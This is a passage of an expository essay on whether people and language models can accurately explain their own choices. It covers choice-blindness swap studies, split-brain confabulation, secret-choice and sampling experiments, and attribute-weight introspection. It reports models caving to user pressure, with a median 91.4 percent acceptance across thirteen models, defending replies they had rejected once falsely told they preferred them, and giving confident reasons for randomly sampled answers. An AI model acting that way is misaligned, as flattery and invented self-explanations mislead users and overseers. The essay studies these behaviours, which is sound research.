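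Training experiments favor the view that people remember simple sums rather than count them out. If people solved 4 + 3 by counting, they would pass through 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, so practicing it should make them faster at those sums too. Campbell and Chen found no such benefit in three experiments with 108 people, reported in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, although it does appear when people count through the alphabet. However, Baroody argues in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)* that the evidence for memory is not decisive.

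Brain scans have not settled the question. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023) reports scans of 128 people aged eight and over. In the youngest, who often still count, activity in part of the parietal cortex increased with the size of the sum. This response grew stronger with age, but only for sums in which both numbers were 4 or less. That fits the idea that counting speeds up and never disappears, but a brain region can support more than one procedure. Later data from first- and sixth-graders fit the memory account better.

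So we do not know whether adults who say they "just knew" are wrong. Their report is true if they remembered the answer, but if they counted, it describes their experience accurately and misses the procedure that produced the answer. Either way, it differs from Claude's explanation, which gave steps where the adults report none.

People seem to describe their procedures more accurately when the steps are slow enough to notice. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, 106 Dutch children solved simple multiplication problems and then described how they had done it. Their descriptions largely predicted their speed and errors in the ways earlier research would suggest. This is indirect evidence that the descriptions were accurate, but it gives little reason to dismiss reports about arithmetic in general.

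### Did the model answer a different question?

A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" often wants to see whether the pupil can justify the result. Claude's reply justifies its answer well. The model may have answered the question "How does one add 36 and 59?", in which case it made no claim about its own processing, so it misreported nothing. It did write "I added the ones," in the first person and past tense, but people also talk that way when they demonstrate a method on a blackboard. This objection is weaker for adults who say they just knew the answer, because nobody would teach addition that way.

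The exchange about 36 + 59 cannot rule out the objection that the model was explaining how to add rather than describing its own computation. Researchers could test this by asking two questions in separate copies of the conversation. In one, they would ask how a pupil should add the numbers. In the other, they would ask what the model computed between reading the problem and writing 95, and tell it to describe the school method only if it had used that method, and to say if it could not tell. If the model then answered that it could not tell, its original reply was probably a lesson in addition. If it still claimed to have carried a 1, the claim would be hard to defend as an answer to a different question.

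Even a correct description would need checking, because a model trained after March 2025 may have read about the two pathways in Anthropic's paper and could repeat the finding without any access to its own processing. Researchers could give a second model, acting as a matched observer, the same conversation and ask it how the first model did the sum. If the second model answered equally well, the first would have shown no privileged access.

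Researchers could also change the procedure without changing the conversation. While the model worked out the sum, they could weaken the last-digit pathway slightly, so that the model relied more on its estimate but still answered 95. They would then remove the interference and ask how it got the answer. An explanation based on the actual process should shift toward estimation, at least on average over many sums, while one based on general beliefs about addition should stay the same. The answer must stay 95 because a model that had written 98 might change its explanation just to make sense of the 98.

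### Learning to add and learning to describe addition

Training gives us good reason to expect a mismatch even if the model took the question as intended. It adjusts a network's connections so that the network gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in the text. When the text contains a sum and its result, any adjustment that makes the right number more likely helps, whether or not it resembles what children learn. The adjustments for text that explains a sum favor the words people use, and people write about carrying. This training never compares the explanation with the pathways that produced the number. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model learns to do addition by one process and to explain it by another, so it can become very good at both without its explanations describing its own computation any more accurately.

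People's explanations of how they did a sum can differ from how they actually did it in a similar way. A teacher can correct the steps a child writes on paper, but not the ones an adult goes through in less than a second. If years of practice turn slow counting into fast counting, nobody can tell the adult that "I just knew" is the wrong description. Researchers do have some access to a model's hidden steps, and could use it to train the model to describe them.

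## Defending a choice one did not make: swapped options

To show that someone has misexplained a choice, an experimenter normally has to find out what caused it. Swapping the options removes this need. The experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose with the one she rejected, then asks why she chose it. She did not choose this option, so any reasons she gives for choosing it are wrong, whatever caused her real choice.

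### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on 3 of the 15 trials secretly swapped it for the rejected one. People pointed out only 13 percent of these swaps at the time. Otherwise they accepted the wrong face and explained why they had preferred it. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

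According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, some of the reasons people gave fit only the face in the swapped photograph. For example, if someone praised a pair of earrings but the woman she had picked wore none, the earrings could not have been what attracted her. Other reasons fit only the face the person had originally chosen. Someone who gave such a reason had remembered something about her real choice, even if she did not object to the photograph, so an unreported swap is not always a case of confabulation.

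In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no experimental program had taken up. Their boldest suggestion, that people may confabulate about their real choices too, rests on a comparison of the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that these reasons did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotionality or complexity. This is weak evidence, because a true report and an invented one can sound alike. People may also have sincerely described what they liked about the face in front of them, whether or not it had been swapped.

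### Noticing without objecting

The figure of 13 percent counts only the swaps that people mentioned. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect, and that people had not just been afraid to say that something seemed odd. Later experiments give more reason to doubt this. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 17 percent of the swaps as they occurred. More people mentioned the swaps when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task, which brought the number who had reported at least one to 24. Taya and colleagues caution that some of these late reports may have been guesses.

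Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps but keep quiet. They asked 41 people to choose between pairs of color photographs, and on 8 of 30 trials they swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People looked at the picture for five seconds, then explained their choice aloud. They objected to 56 percent of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. People identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass, and wrongly picked about 3 percent of the other pairs.

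Ten people objected to none of the 8 swaps, yet later identified an average of 6.7 of them. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whatever picture they saw. These people were playing along. Their explanations were false, but they were not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they are saying.

Pupils widen when people are surprised, and they widened more for swapped pictures than for real choices, whether or not the person objected. This result is harder to interpret than the memory test because the brain might register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it, and because an earlier study attributed the same widening to mental effort.

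The evidence was also weaker for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. But they identified only 53 percent of the swaps they had objected to aloud, so they had evidently forgotten many they had noticed. If they forgot at the same rate the swaps they had noticed but not mentioned, they had noticed roughly half of those they let pass.

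These rates may not apply to the 2005 experiment, in which people objected far less often. Grassi and colleagues argue that a good card trick gives people strong evidence that they have misremembered, since otherwise a photograph changed in their hand or the experimenter is cheating. On that view, accepting the wrong face is a sensible mistake. The reasons people then give for having chosen it are still ill-grounded.

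*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 56 people in Buenos Aires before a presidential election. Magicians posing as researchers secretly reversed some of the answers, then asked people to justify the reversed answers. People noticed something wrong with 40 percent of them, but they blamed themselves, and nobody suspected a trick.

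### When a swap succeeds

People accept swaps more readily when they care little about the choice or are unsure of it. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people objected more often when they had been confident in their choice. In an online version of the Argentine survey, people let 55 percent of 4,848 reversed answers stand, but the software had moved each answer only just past the midpoint of the scale. Someone who had strongly agreed with a statement only had to accept that they slightly disagreed.

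Defending a swapped choice can also change what people like, at least briefly. In a study by Taya and colleagues, participants rated the face they had picked above the one they had rejected, but the gap was less than half as large after a swap as after they had explained a real choice. About two weeks later, the difference had disappeared. In an Argentine experiment, none of the people interviewed in the street changed their voting intention, although a similar Swedish experiment had found that reversed answers could shift votes.

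In *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) studied people who had little internal evidence about what they had chosen. They showed 30 people a superimposed face and spiral and let them choose which to attend to. A computer estimated each choice from the electrical activity of the person's brain and displayed its estimate as feedback, but on a quarter of the trials it displayed the opposite. Although people knew the feedback could be deceptive, it still influenced their reports, which matched the computer's actual estimate 71 percent of the time after honest feedback and 57 percent after deceptive feedback.

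After deceptive feedback, people's confident reports were less accurate (46 percent) than their hesitant ones (66 percent). They were most confident in their errors when their brain activity had only weakly and inconsistently distinguished the face from the spiral. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence about a choice with external cues, and rely mainly on the cues when the internal evidence is poor. If so, confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is confabulating.

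The computer was right only about 78 percent of the time in training, so some of the "deceptive" feedback must have been true, and a person who confidently agreed with it would have counted as confabulating. The computer's errors should lower the match equally after both kinds of feedback, so they cannot explain why it fell from 71 to 57 percent. They could explain part of the reversal in confidence, although the researchers found no sign in practice trials that the computer erred more often when the brain signals were weak.

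People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. Here too, people seem to infer what they chose partly from outward signs.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the swap experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided people through describing how they had chosen. With this guidance, people detected most of the swaps. The result suggests that people can report more about their choices than ordinary questions reveal. It does not show that they can identify what caused their choices, because describing a choice carefully would also help them remember which face they had picked, which is enough to detect a swap.

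### Annotators who judge chatbot replies

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reports a swap experiment on people and a similar one on language models. Both used pairs of chatbot replies, because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs. For four of them, the page that asked for reasons showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The workers did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none.

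Wu then had language models sort the 200 written justifications by which reply each one fit, with manual checks. In 18, the worker pointed out the swap. Another 42 fit the substituted reply, 69 fit the reply the worker had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to assign. Only the 42, or 21 percent, are clear cases of people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. One of these workers had preferred a reply that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information."

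Wu interprets the 69 justifications that fit the original reply as signs of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that some workers never read the substituted text. They had just chosen a reply and had no reason to check it again, so they may have described their real choice accurately from memory. Nine workers who had accepted every swap also described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on how often people failed to notice.

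Wu also argues that unnoticed swaps threaten chatbot training. In a simulation, reversing 10 percent of the training judgments lowered a standard measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers could easily overlook the damage. But the workers in the experiment had recorded their choices before the swap, so failing to notice it did not reverse any judgment.

### Models told that they chose the other reply

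To test the models, Wu replaced the swap with a false statement about which reply they had preferred. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, judged 200 pairs of replies and gave reasons. The user's next message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent.

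In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive." When the user then thanked it for preferring A, it praised the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant." This looks like choice blindness, but the model's first answer and both replies were still in the conversation, whereas the person holding the wrong photograph could rely only on memory. A model can therefore correct the user by reading the conversation, as anyone could, without privileged access to how it chose.

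To test how much the written reasons mattered, Wu had the models give only a label, such as "B," in their first answer. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution in 51.7 percent of cases, up from 1.5 percent. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the falsehood only by comparing it with their earlier reasons.

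DeepSeek-R1 could still have caught the error, because the label alone contradicted the user. It may have overlooked the label, or it may have given more weight to the user's statement once there was no argument for the other side in the conversation. The result shows that detection in some models depends on what the conversation contains, but not that a model with a longer record knows more about how it made its choice.

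### Failing to notice or going along

Another of Wu's conditions shows how readily models go along with a user. The user correctly stated which reply the model had preferred, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median acceptance rate was 91.4 percent. Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had mixed this condition with the false-attribution condition.

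Here the user made no false claim for the model to detect, and accepting meant changing the verdict. Models that had almost always corrected a false attribution changed their verdicts under mild pressure. A model that gives in to a user's opinion may also give in to a user's mistake about what it said. When one of the six more susceptible models defended the wrong reply, it could have missed the contradiction, noticed it and complied, or reconsidered and decided that the user's reply was better.

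Wu found that models accepted the false attribution more readily when their original preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the reply that human annotators rejected. Some of these picks were probably poor, and a model that looked again could have had good reason to abandon them.

Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by adapting Grassi and colleagues' memory test. After a model defended the wrong reply, they would ask neutrally which reply it had named in its first answer. If it could not say, it had probably misread the conversation. If it answered correctly, it might have been complying all along, or it might have read the label correctly only when the question directed it there. With people, a correct answer is stronger evidence that they noticed the swap at the time, because they have no record of their choice to check.

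### Answers labeled as the model's own

Models sometimes stick to their first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. They either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx." Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible.

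This preference depended on who the model was told had written the answer, which an experimenter can change. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2 percent of the time, about as often as when no answer was visible. They interpret this as a drive for self-consistency.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability p of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability a recommends the other option. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the first answer is right should become:

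p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the model's confidence should fall to about 0.63, and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the formula recommends. Here, that would reduce confidence to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence, but Gemma still gave too much weight to opposing advice. A model can therefore cling to a choice until someone objects and then abandon it, without examining how it made the choice in either case.

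Kumaran and colleagues ran a further experiment that comes close to swapping the model's choice, much as other researchers attribute to a model words it did not write to see whether it disowns them. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model changed the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was rereading the question and not merely copying its earlier answer. The model could reject the planted answer by solving the problem again, without detecting that anyone had tampered with the conversation. This check is much less useful when the choice is between two faces or two similar replies, because a fresh judgment may differ from the original one.

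## When the cause lies outside the speaker: split brains and sampled answers

A shopper who misses the effect of position still chooses and explains with one intact brain. After surgery to separate the brain's hemispheres, the half that speaks may never receive the information that caused an act. A language model's answer can also have a cause that the network cannot access when it explains the answer, because the software picks each word by a random draw outside the network.

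### The claw and the shovel

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to one hemisphere by flashing it to one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move toward it.

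Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this method in the best-known test of a split-brain patient's explanations. They showed the man's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set of cards. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when they asked him why, he began, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

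He correctly explained why he chose the chicken, because his speaking hemisphere had seen the claw. It had not seen the snow, so he explained the shovel by relating it to the claw. He sounded equally sure of both explanations, and a listener who did not know about the snow could not have told which one was wrong. Someone who had seen only the claw and the two chosen cards might well have linked the shovel to a chicken coop too. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* emphasizes that he could have said "I don't know."

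*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes similar tests on a patient called P.S., whose right hemisphere could read but not speak. When the experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to that hemisphere, he stood. They asked him why, and he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." He may have inferred this need from the fact that he was standing, though we normally take a person's word for such things.

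Gazzaniga attributes these answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes sense of whatever the person does and so maintains the feeling of being one person. LeDoux and colleagues recall that researchers at the time also drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. On that account, a patient is disturbed to find his body doing something he did not initiate, and coming up with a reason relieves the tension. But the answers would look the same if the patient were calmly inferring his reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson think everyone does.

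Because the experimenters knew what they had shown to each hemisphere, the tests are good evidence that a person can explain an act fluently and sincerely without any information about its cause. They are weaker evidence about people with intact brains. If everyone has an interpreter, it usually has far more information in an intact brain, and the tests don't measure how often it has to make up for missing information.

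### How divided are the patients?

The evidence also comes from very few people. According to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, about a dozen patients have taken part in countless studies. P.S. was unusual even among them. *A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes him as the first split-brain patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres. He could answer questions by picking out Scrabble letters with his left hand, and he spelled "race car driver" this way as the job he wanted, although he said "draftsman" aloud. A patient whose right hemisphere could not read would have stayed in his chair when the command appeared, so he would have had no action to explain.

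Later work suggests that the hemispheres are less isolated than the early tests implied. In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues set out what twelve researchers could agree on. Patients can report, by speech or with either hand, that something has appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. A patient in an early study who said he had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that he could not identify what appeared there. One patient was better at matching pictures to each other on the left and pictures to words on the right, whether answering aloud or with either hand. Perception therefore seems largely divided, while control over responses seems to stay unified under some conditions.

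In one of Gazzaniga's favorite examples, he flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The left hemisphere, which mainly controls that hand, had seen only "face," so either some information about the smile had crossed over or the right hemisphere had some control over the hand. De Haan and colleagues discuss both possibilities. Surgeons leave deeper brain connections intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also have learned to cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

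If some information about the snow did reach the speaking hemisphere, the man with the shovel was more like the shoppers, who missed a cause they might have noticed. His explanation would still have been wrong. It seems unlikely that he knew about the snow but could not find the word for it, because someone searching for a word does not usually offer a confident story about a chicken coop. De Haan and colleagues suggest this kind of difficulty for a different patient, who named a number only after a series of guesses.

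The twelve researchers do not claim to know whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. If there is only one, the speaker's own mind registered the snow, but his speech had no access to it. They propose asking a patient to pick one of four options silently and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, which a brain scan could detect in each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree about a quarter of the time. The test assumes that a silent choice leaves some trace in the brain before anyone reports it, whereas a language model may have no such choice to detect.

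### Secret choices in a language model

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers across runs were spread over all ten. The text before the answer was the same in every run, and identical text leaves a network in identical internal states, so no run could have contained a choice that the others lacked.

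This argument does not rule out that a model made the same secret choice every time, but its later answers should then have clustered on that option, as they did when Shkolnikov supplied the choice. When he added a sentence to the prompt saying that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. In a separate test, he asked for the two-digit number behind the chosen option, and both models recovered it in all 160 readouts, so they could reliably retain a secret choice when there was one.

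Yifan Luo and coauthors had earlier played a similar guessing game with a model, asked it at several points what its secret was, and interpreted the changing answers as a belief that drifted. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the models had no earlier choice to remember, and almost none when the choice was in the prompt. He argues that the model produces an answer when asked, and we mistake it for a report of an earlier decision.

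He also let sampling pick an option and left the result in the conversation. From then on, the model's answers agreed with the pick about 99 percent of the time. When he asked why it had chosen that option, the model defended whichever one had been sampled. Two copies that were identical until one drew option 3 and the other drew option 7 would therefore explain different choices. A program read only the option number, which the model had to give at the start of its explanation, so the result shows which choice the model defended but not how convincing its reasons were.

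In another version, the prompt said that option 8 had been chosen because it was even-numbered. The models gave that reason, so they do not always make up a new one. However, Shkolnikov had picked the option and written the reason himself, and the network had never chosen option 8 because it was even. Anyone reading the conversation could have given the same explanation.

These results come from one researcher and two mid-sized models that had no chance to make notes. A model that writes a reasoning trace could record a choice there and use that record in a later answer.

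### A draw at 55 to 45

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to spend the weekend on the coast or in the mountains. The network gives "coast" a probability of 55 percent and "mountains" 45 percent. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the coast if it is below 0.55 and the mountains otherwise. It draws 0.71, so the chatbot recommends the mountains, and the user asks, "Why the mountains?"

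The network would have computed the same probabilities if the software had drawn 0.30 and picked the coast, so nothing in the network can explain why one answer came out instead of the other. The network even gave the coast a slightly higher probability.

The network does contain whatever produced the odds. Perhaps the user had mentioned hiking, and without that remark the mountains would have had only a 20 percent chance. The remark then helps explain why the mountains were a likely recommendation. It does not explain why the chatbot recommended them over the coast this time, because the chatbot also took the remark into account in the runs where it recommended the coast. The only explanation for that is that the odds were nearly even and the random draw selected the mountains.

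A truthful reply would be something like "You mentioned hiking, which counted in favor of the mountains, but it was nearly a toss-up, and I could just as easily have said the coast." To have good grounds for this reply, the model would need information about the odds and how the remark about hiking changed them. A model without that information could still correctly say that its answers involve a random draw and that it cannot tell how close this one was. That would be a theory-driven report, since anyone who knows how chatbots work could say the same.

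A chatbot that recommends the mountains over the coast is more likely to explain its choice by praising the trails than by saying that the answer was sampled from two almost equally likely options. The trails may justify the recommendation, but presenting them as its cause makes a near tie sound like a settled preference. If a hundred users sent the same message, about 55 would be told to visit the coast and 45 the mountains, and each could get an equally confident explanation.

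How much an explanation leaves out depends on the odds. The reasons behind the odds explain nearly everything about an answer that had a 99 percent probability, but if the other answer appears, they explain why it was unlikely, and only the random draw explains why it appeared. Lowering the temperature changes little when two answers are almost equally likely. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of the coast answer from 55 to only about 60 percent. If the software always picked the answer with the highest score, every user would get the coast answer, and the network's scores would fully explain why.

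Many sampling rules discard unlikely words before the draw, which limits the problem. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen a log of equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings when it recorded seven. His sampling rule left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A user who asked why the model gave such an answer might be told that it had miscounted, which would be a sensible guess if a person had made the mistake, even though the random draw had produced it.

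Shkolnikov also replaced the sampler with a coin toss that ignored the model's probabilities. The coin chose the false answer about 53 percent of the time, although the models preferred the true one in most cases. Someone who saw only the conversation could not have told whether a false answer came from the network's preference, the sampler or the coin.

### A reason elsewhere and no reason at all

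The man with the shovel gave a wrong reason for his choice, although one of his hemispheres had seen the snow that explained it. With a patient such as P.S., an experimenter could have tried asking the right hemisphere to spell out the reason. Nobody can do this for the weekend recommendation. The random number exists only in the software that made the draw, so a complete record of the network's activations up to that point would not include it. Finding the number would not reveal a better reason either, because the number had nothing to do with coasts or mountains.

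One could argue that the sampler is part of the speaker, because users talk to the whole system and not just to the network. On that view, the random draw resembles the snowy scene, since it happens in one part of the system while another part writes the explanation. The cause would then lie inside the speaker, but the truthful answer to the user is still that the choice was close and chance decided it.

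It also suggests a remedy. Engineers could have the software add the odds to the conversation after each important choice. The model would still be reading a record, but an accurate one. Since both of Shkolnikov's models reliably reported a choice that he had written into the prompt, they might report the odds just as reliably, although he did not test this.

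## Self-reports that are largely right: how much each attribute counted

Explaining the chatbot's weekend recommendation properly would have required knowing how much the remark about hiking had counted. People and language models can both report this fairly well in one kind of task. The psychologist Adam Morris worked on two studies that used the same method, one of people and one of models. A person or model repeatedly chooses between two options that differ in several attributes, such as the size of a home and the noise around it. The researchers estimate from the choices how heavily each attribute counted (its attribute weight). They then ask the person or model for the weights and compare the answers with the estimates, which serve as ground truth.

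### From choices to weights to a score

Suppose Ana is choosing between apartments that differ in size, light and noise. The researchers assume that she picks apartment A over apartment B with probability:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−V)], where V = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

Each d is A's lead over B on one attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's full range, and each w is the weight Ana gives the attribute. If sizes run from 40 to 120 square meters, an apartment that is 40 square meters larger has a lead of 0.5. V is the log-odds that she picks A, so her choices reveal the weights:

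- When A leads by 0.5 in size and the apartments are otherwise equal, she picks A 88 percent of the time. That is a log-odds of 2, so size has a weight of 2/0.5 = 4.
- When A has the same lead in size but trails by 0.5 in light, she picks it 73 percent of the time, a log-odds of 1. The poorer light cost it 1, so light has a weight of 2.
- When A has the same lead in size but is noisier by 0.5, she picks it 62 percent of the time, a log-odds of 0.5. The noise cost it 1.5, so noise has a weight of −3.

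In a real experiment, all the attributes vary at once and no set of weights fits perfectly, so a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

Ana now rates how much each attribute counted, on a scale from −100 to 100. She gives size 40, light 90 and noise −10. Her score is the correlation between the fitted weights x and her ratings y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

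The fitted weights have a mean of 1 and the ratings a mean of 40. After subtracting these means, the numerator of the correlation is 3 × 0 + 1 × 50 + (−4) × (−50) = 250. The denominator is √(26 × 5,000), or about 361, so the correlation is 0.69. Ana knew which way each attribute counted, but she put light ahead of size and barely mentioned noise.

Ratings of 80, 40 and −60 would score a perfect 1 because they are proportional to the weights. But a crude report can also score well. If Ana had rated size and light at 50 each and noise at −50, she would have scored 0.96, even though she would have reported only that she likes space and light and dislikes noise.

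### People choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked American adults to make 100 choices between options with nine attributes each. In two versions of the study, the options were imaginary homes to rent. In a third, they were real films, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers estimated from each person's choices how much each attribute had counted, and compared these weights with the person's report. The average correlation was 0.80 in one home version, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 in the film version.

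The scores for homes are so high partly because about half of the people seem to have chosen by a single attribute, and they could score close to 1 just by naming it. In the film study, only 15 percent chose this way. Without these people, the averages fall slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 when Morris and colleagues counted only the three attributes that had influenced each person most, so people were not just remembering which attributes they had ignored.

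People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues described three shortcuts: going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute one cares about, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these can be used together, so there are six possible methods, including using no shortcuts. Only 35 and 36 percent of people in the home studies and 47 percent in the film study named their full method correctly. Guessing would give about 17 percent. Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring, because the fitting procedure sometimes picked the wrong shortcuts for simulated choosers whose method the researchers knew.

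Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers measured many traits that might have explained the differences, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves, but none reliably predicted accuracy.

Decision scientists had expected people's reported weights to be less accurate. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But they expected 36 percent of people to name the full method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

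### What paid observers could work out

An accurate report could still be theory-driven, since most people know what matters in a home. People could also have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider might. To test both possibilities, Morris and colleagues recruited matched observers. Each observer reviewed one earlier participant's 100 choices. For each choice, they saw both options for seven seconds and then learned which one the participant had picked. Observers earned a bonus for accurately describing how the participant had chosen, but the participants had no such incentive.

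The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (roughly 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (roughly 0.32). They were also less likely to name the right method.

Nisbett and Bellows had found no such gap, but they compared group averages, whereas Morris and colleagues scored each person separately. The new observers also had more information, because they saw every choice, while the 1977 observers never saw the applicant's file. The choosers' advantage is therefore better evidence for privileged access than the 1977 data were against it. Still, observers reached 0.63 without any such access, so the choosers could have achieved much of their accuracy through inference and common knowledge alone.

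The rest of their accuracy need not have come from observing themselves decide. Someone may have known for years that she hates traffic, and this knowledge could shape both her choices and her report. Nisbett and Wilson would call this knowledge content rather than process. Morris and colleagues looked for evidence of this explanation and found none. Observers who resembled their partner in age, race and other ways were no more accurate, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights any better. But these tests are indirect, because a person can know that she hates traffic without having rented many homes, and a stranger of the same age may not mind it.

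### Telling people to watch how they choose

Another reason not to generalize too quickly is that Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, though not that they would have to report it later. Nisbett and Wilson gave no such instruction. Since everyone in the new studies got the instruction, we cannot tell how much it helped.

The instruction could also have changed how people chose. Someone who watches herself compare homes may soon adopt a rule, such as always taking the quieter one, and follow it for the remaining trials. Her report would then be a memory of a plan, which Nisbett and Wilson would also call content. This explanation would fit the many people who relied on a single attribute, but it is harder to apply to those who weighed several and still scored 0.75 or more on homes. The decision scientists knew about the instruction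 when they predicted 0.44, so they did not think it would make the task easy.

The format of the options also helped people report accurately. Each option appeared as a table that listed its nine attributes by name, whereas someone viewing a real apartment has to notice the traffic for herself. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute might be harder to report when nobody has named it.

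### Random preferences in GPT-4o

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the method to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A model trained on text about housing could guess that people like large condos with high ceilings. To rule out such guesses, the researchers gave the models preferences they could not infer from their original training. They made up 100 roles, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each role, the researchers drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

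They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples never stated the weights. When the models made new choices for the same characters, the weights fitted to those choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had largely worked.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a decision and to report how heavily they had weighted each attribute, without stating the decision itself. Because the models had no earlier choices to look at, they could not have inferred their weights from those choices, as people might have done from memory.

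The researchers also tried to make the reports more accurate. They fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, so the models had to rely on their native ones. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights fitted to the models' choices.

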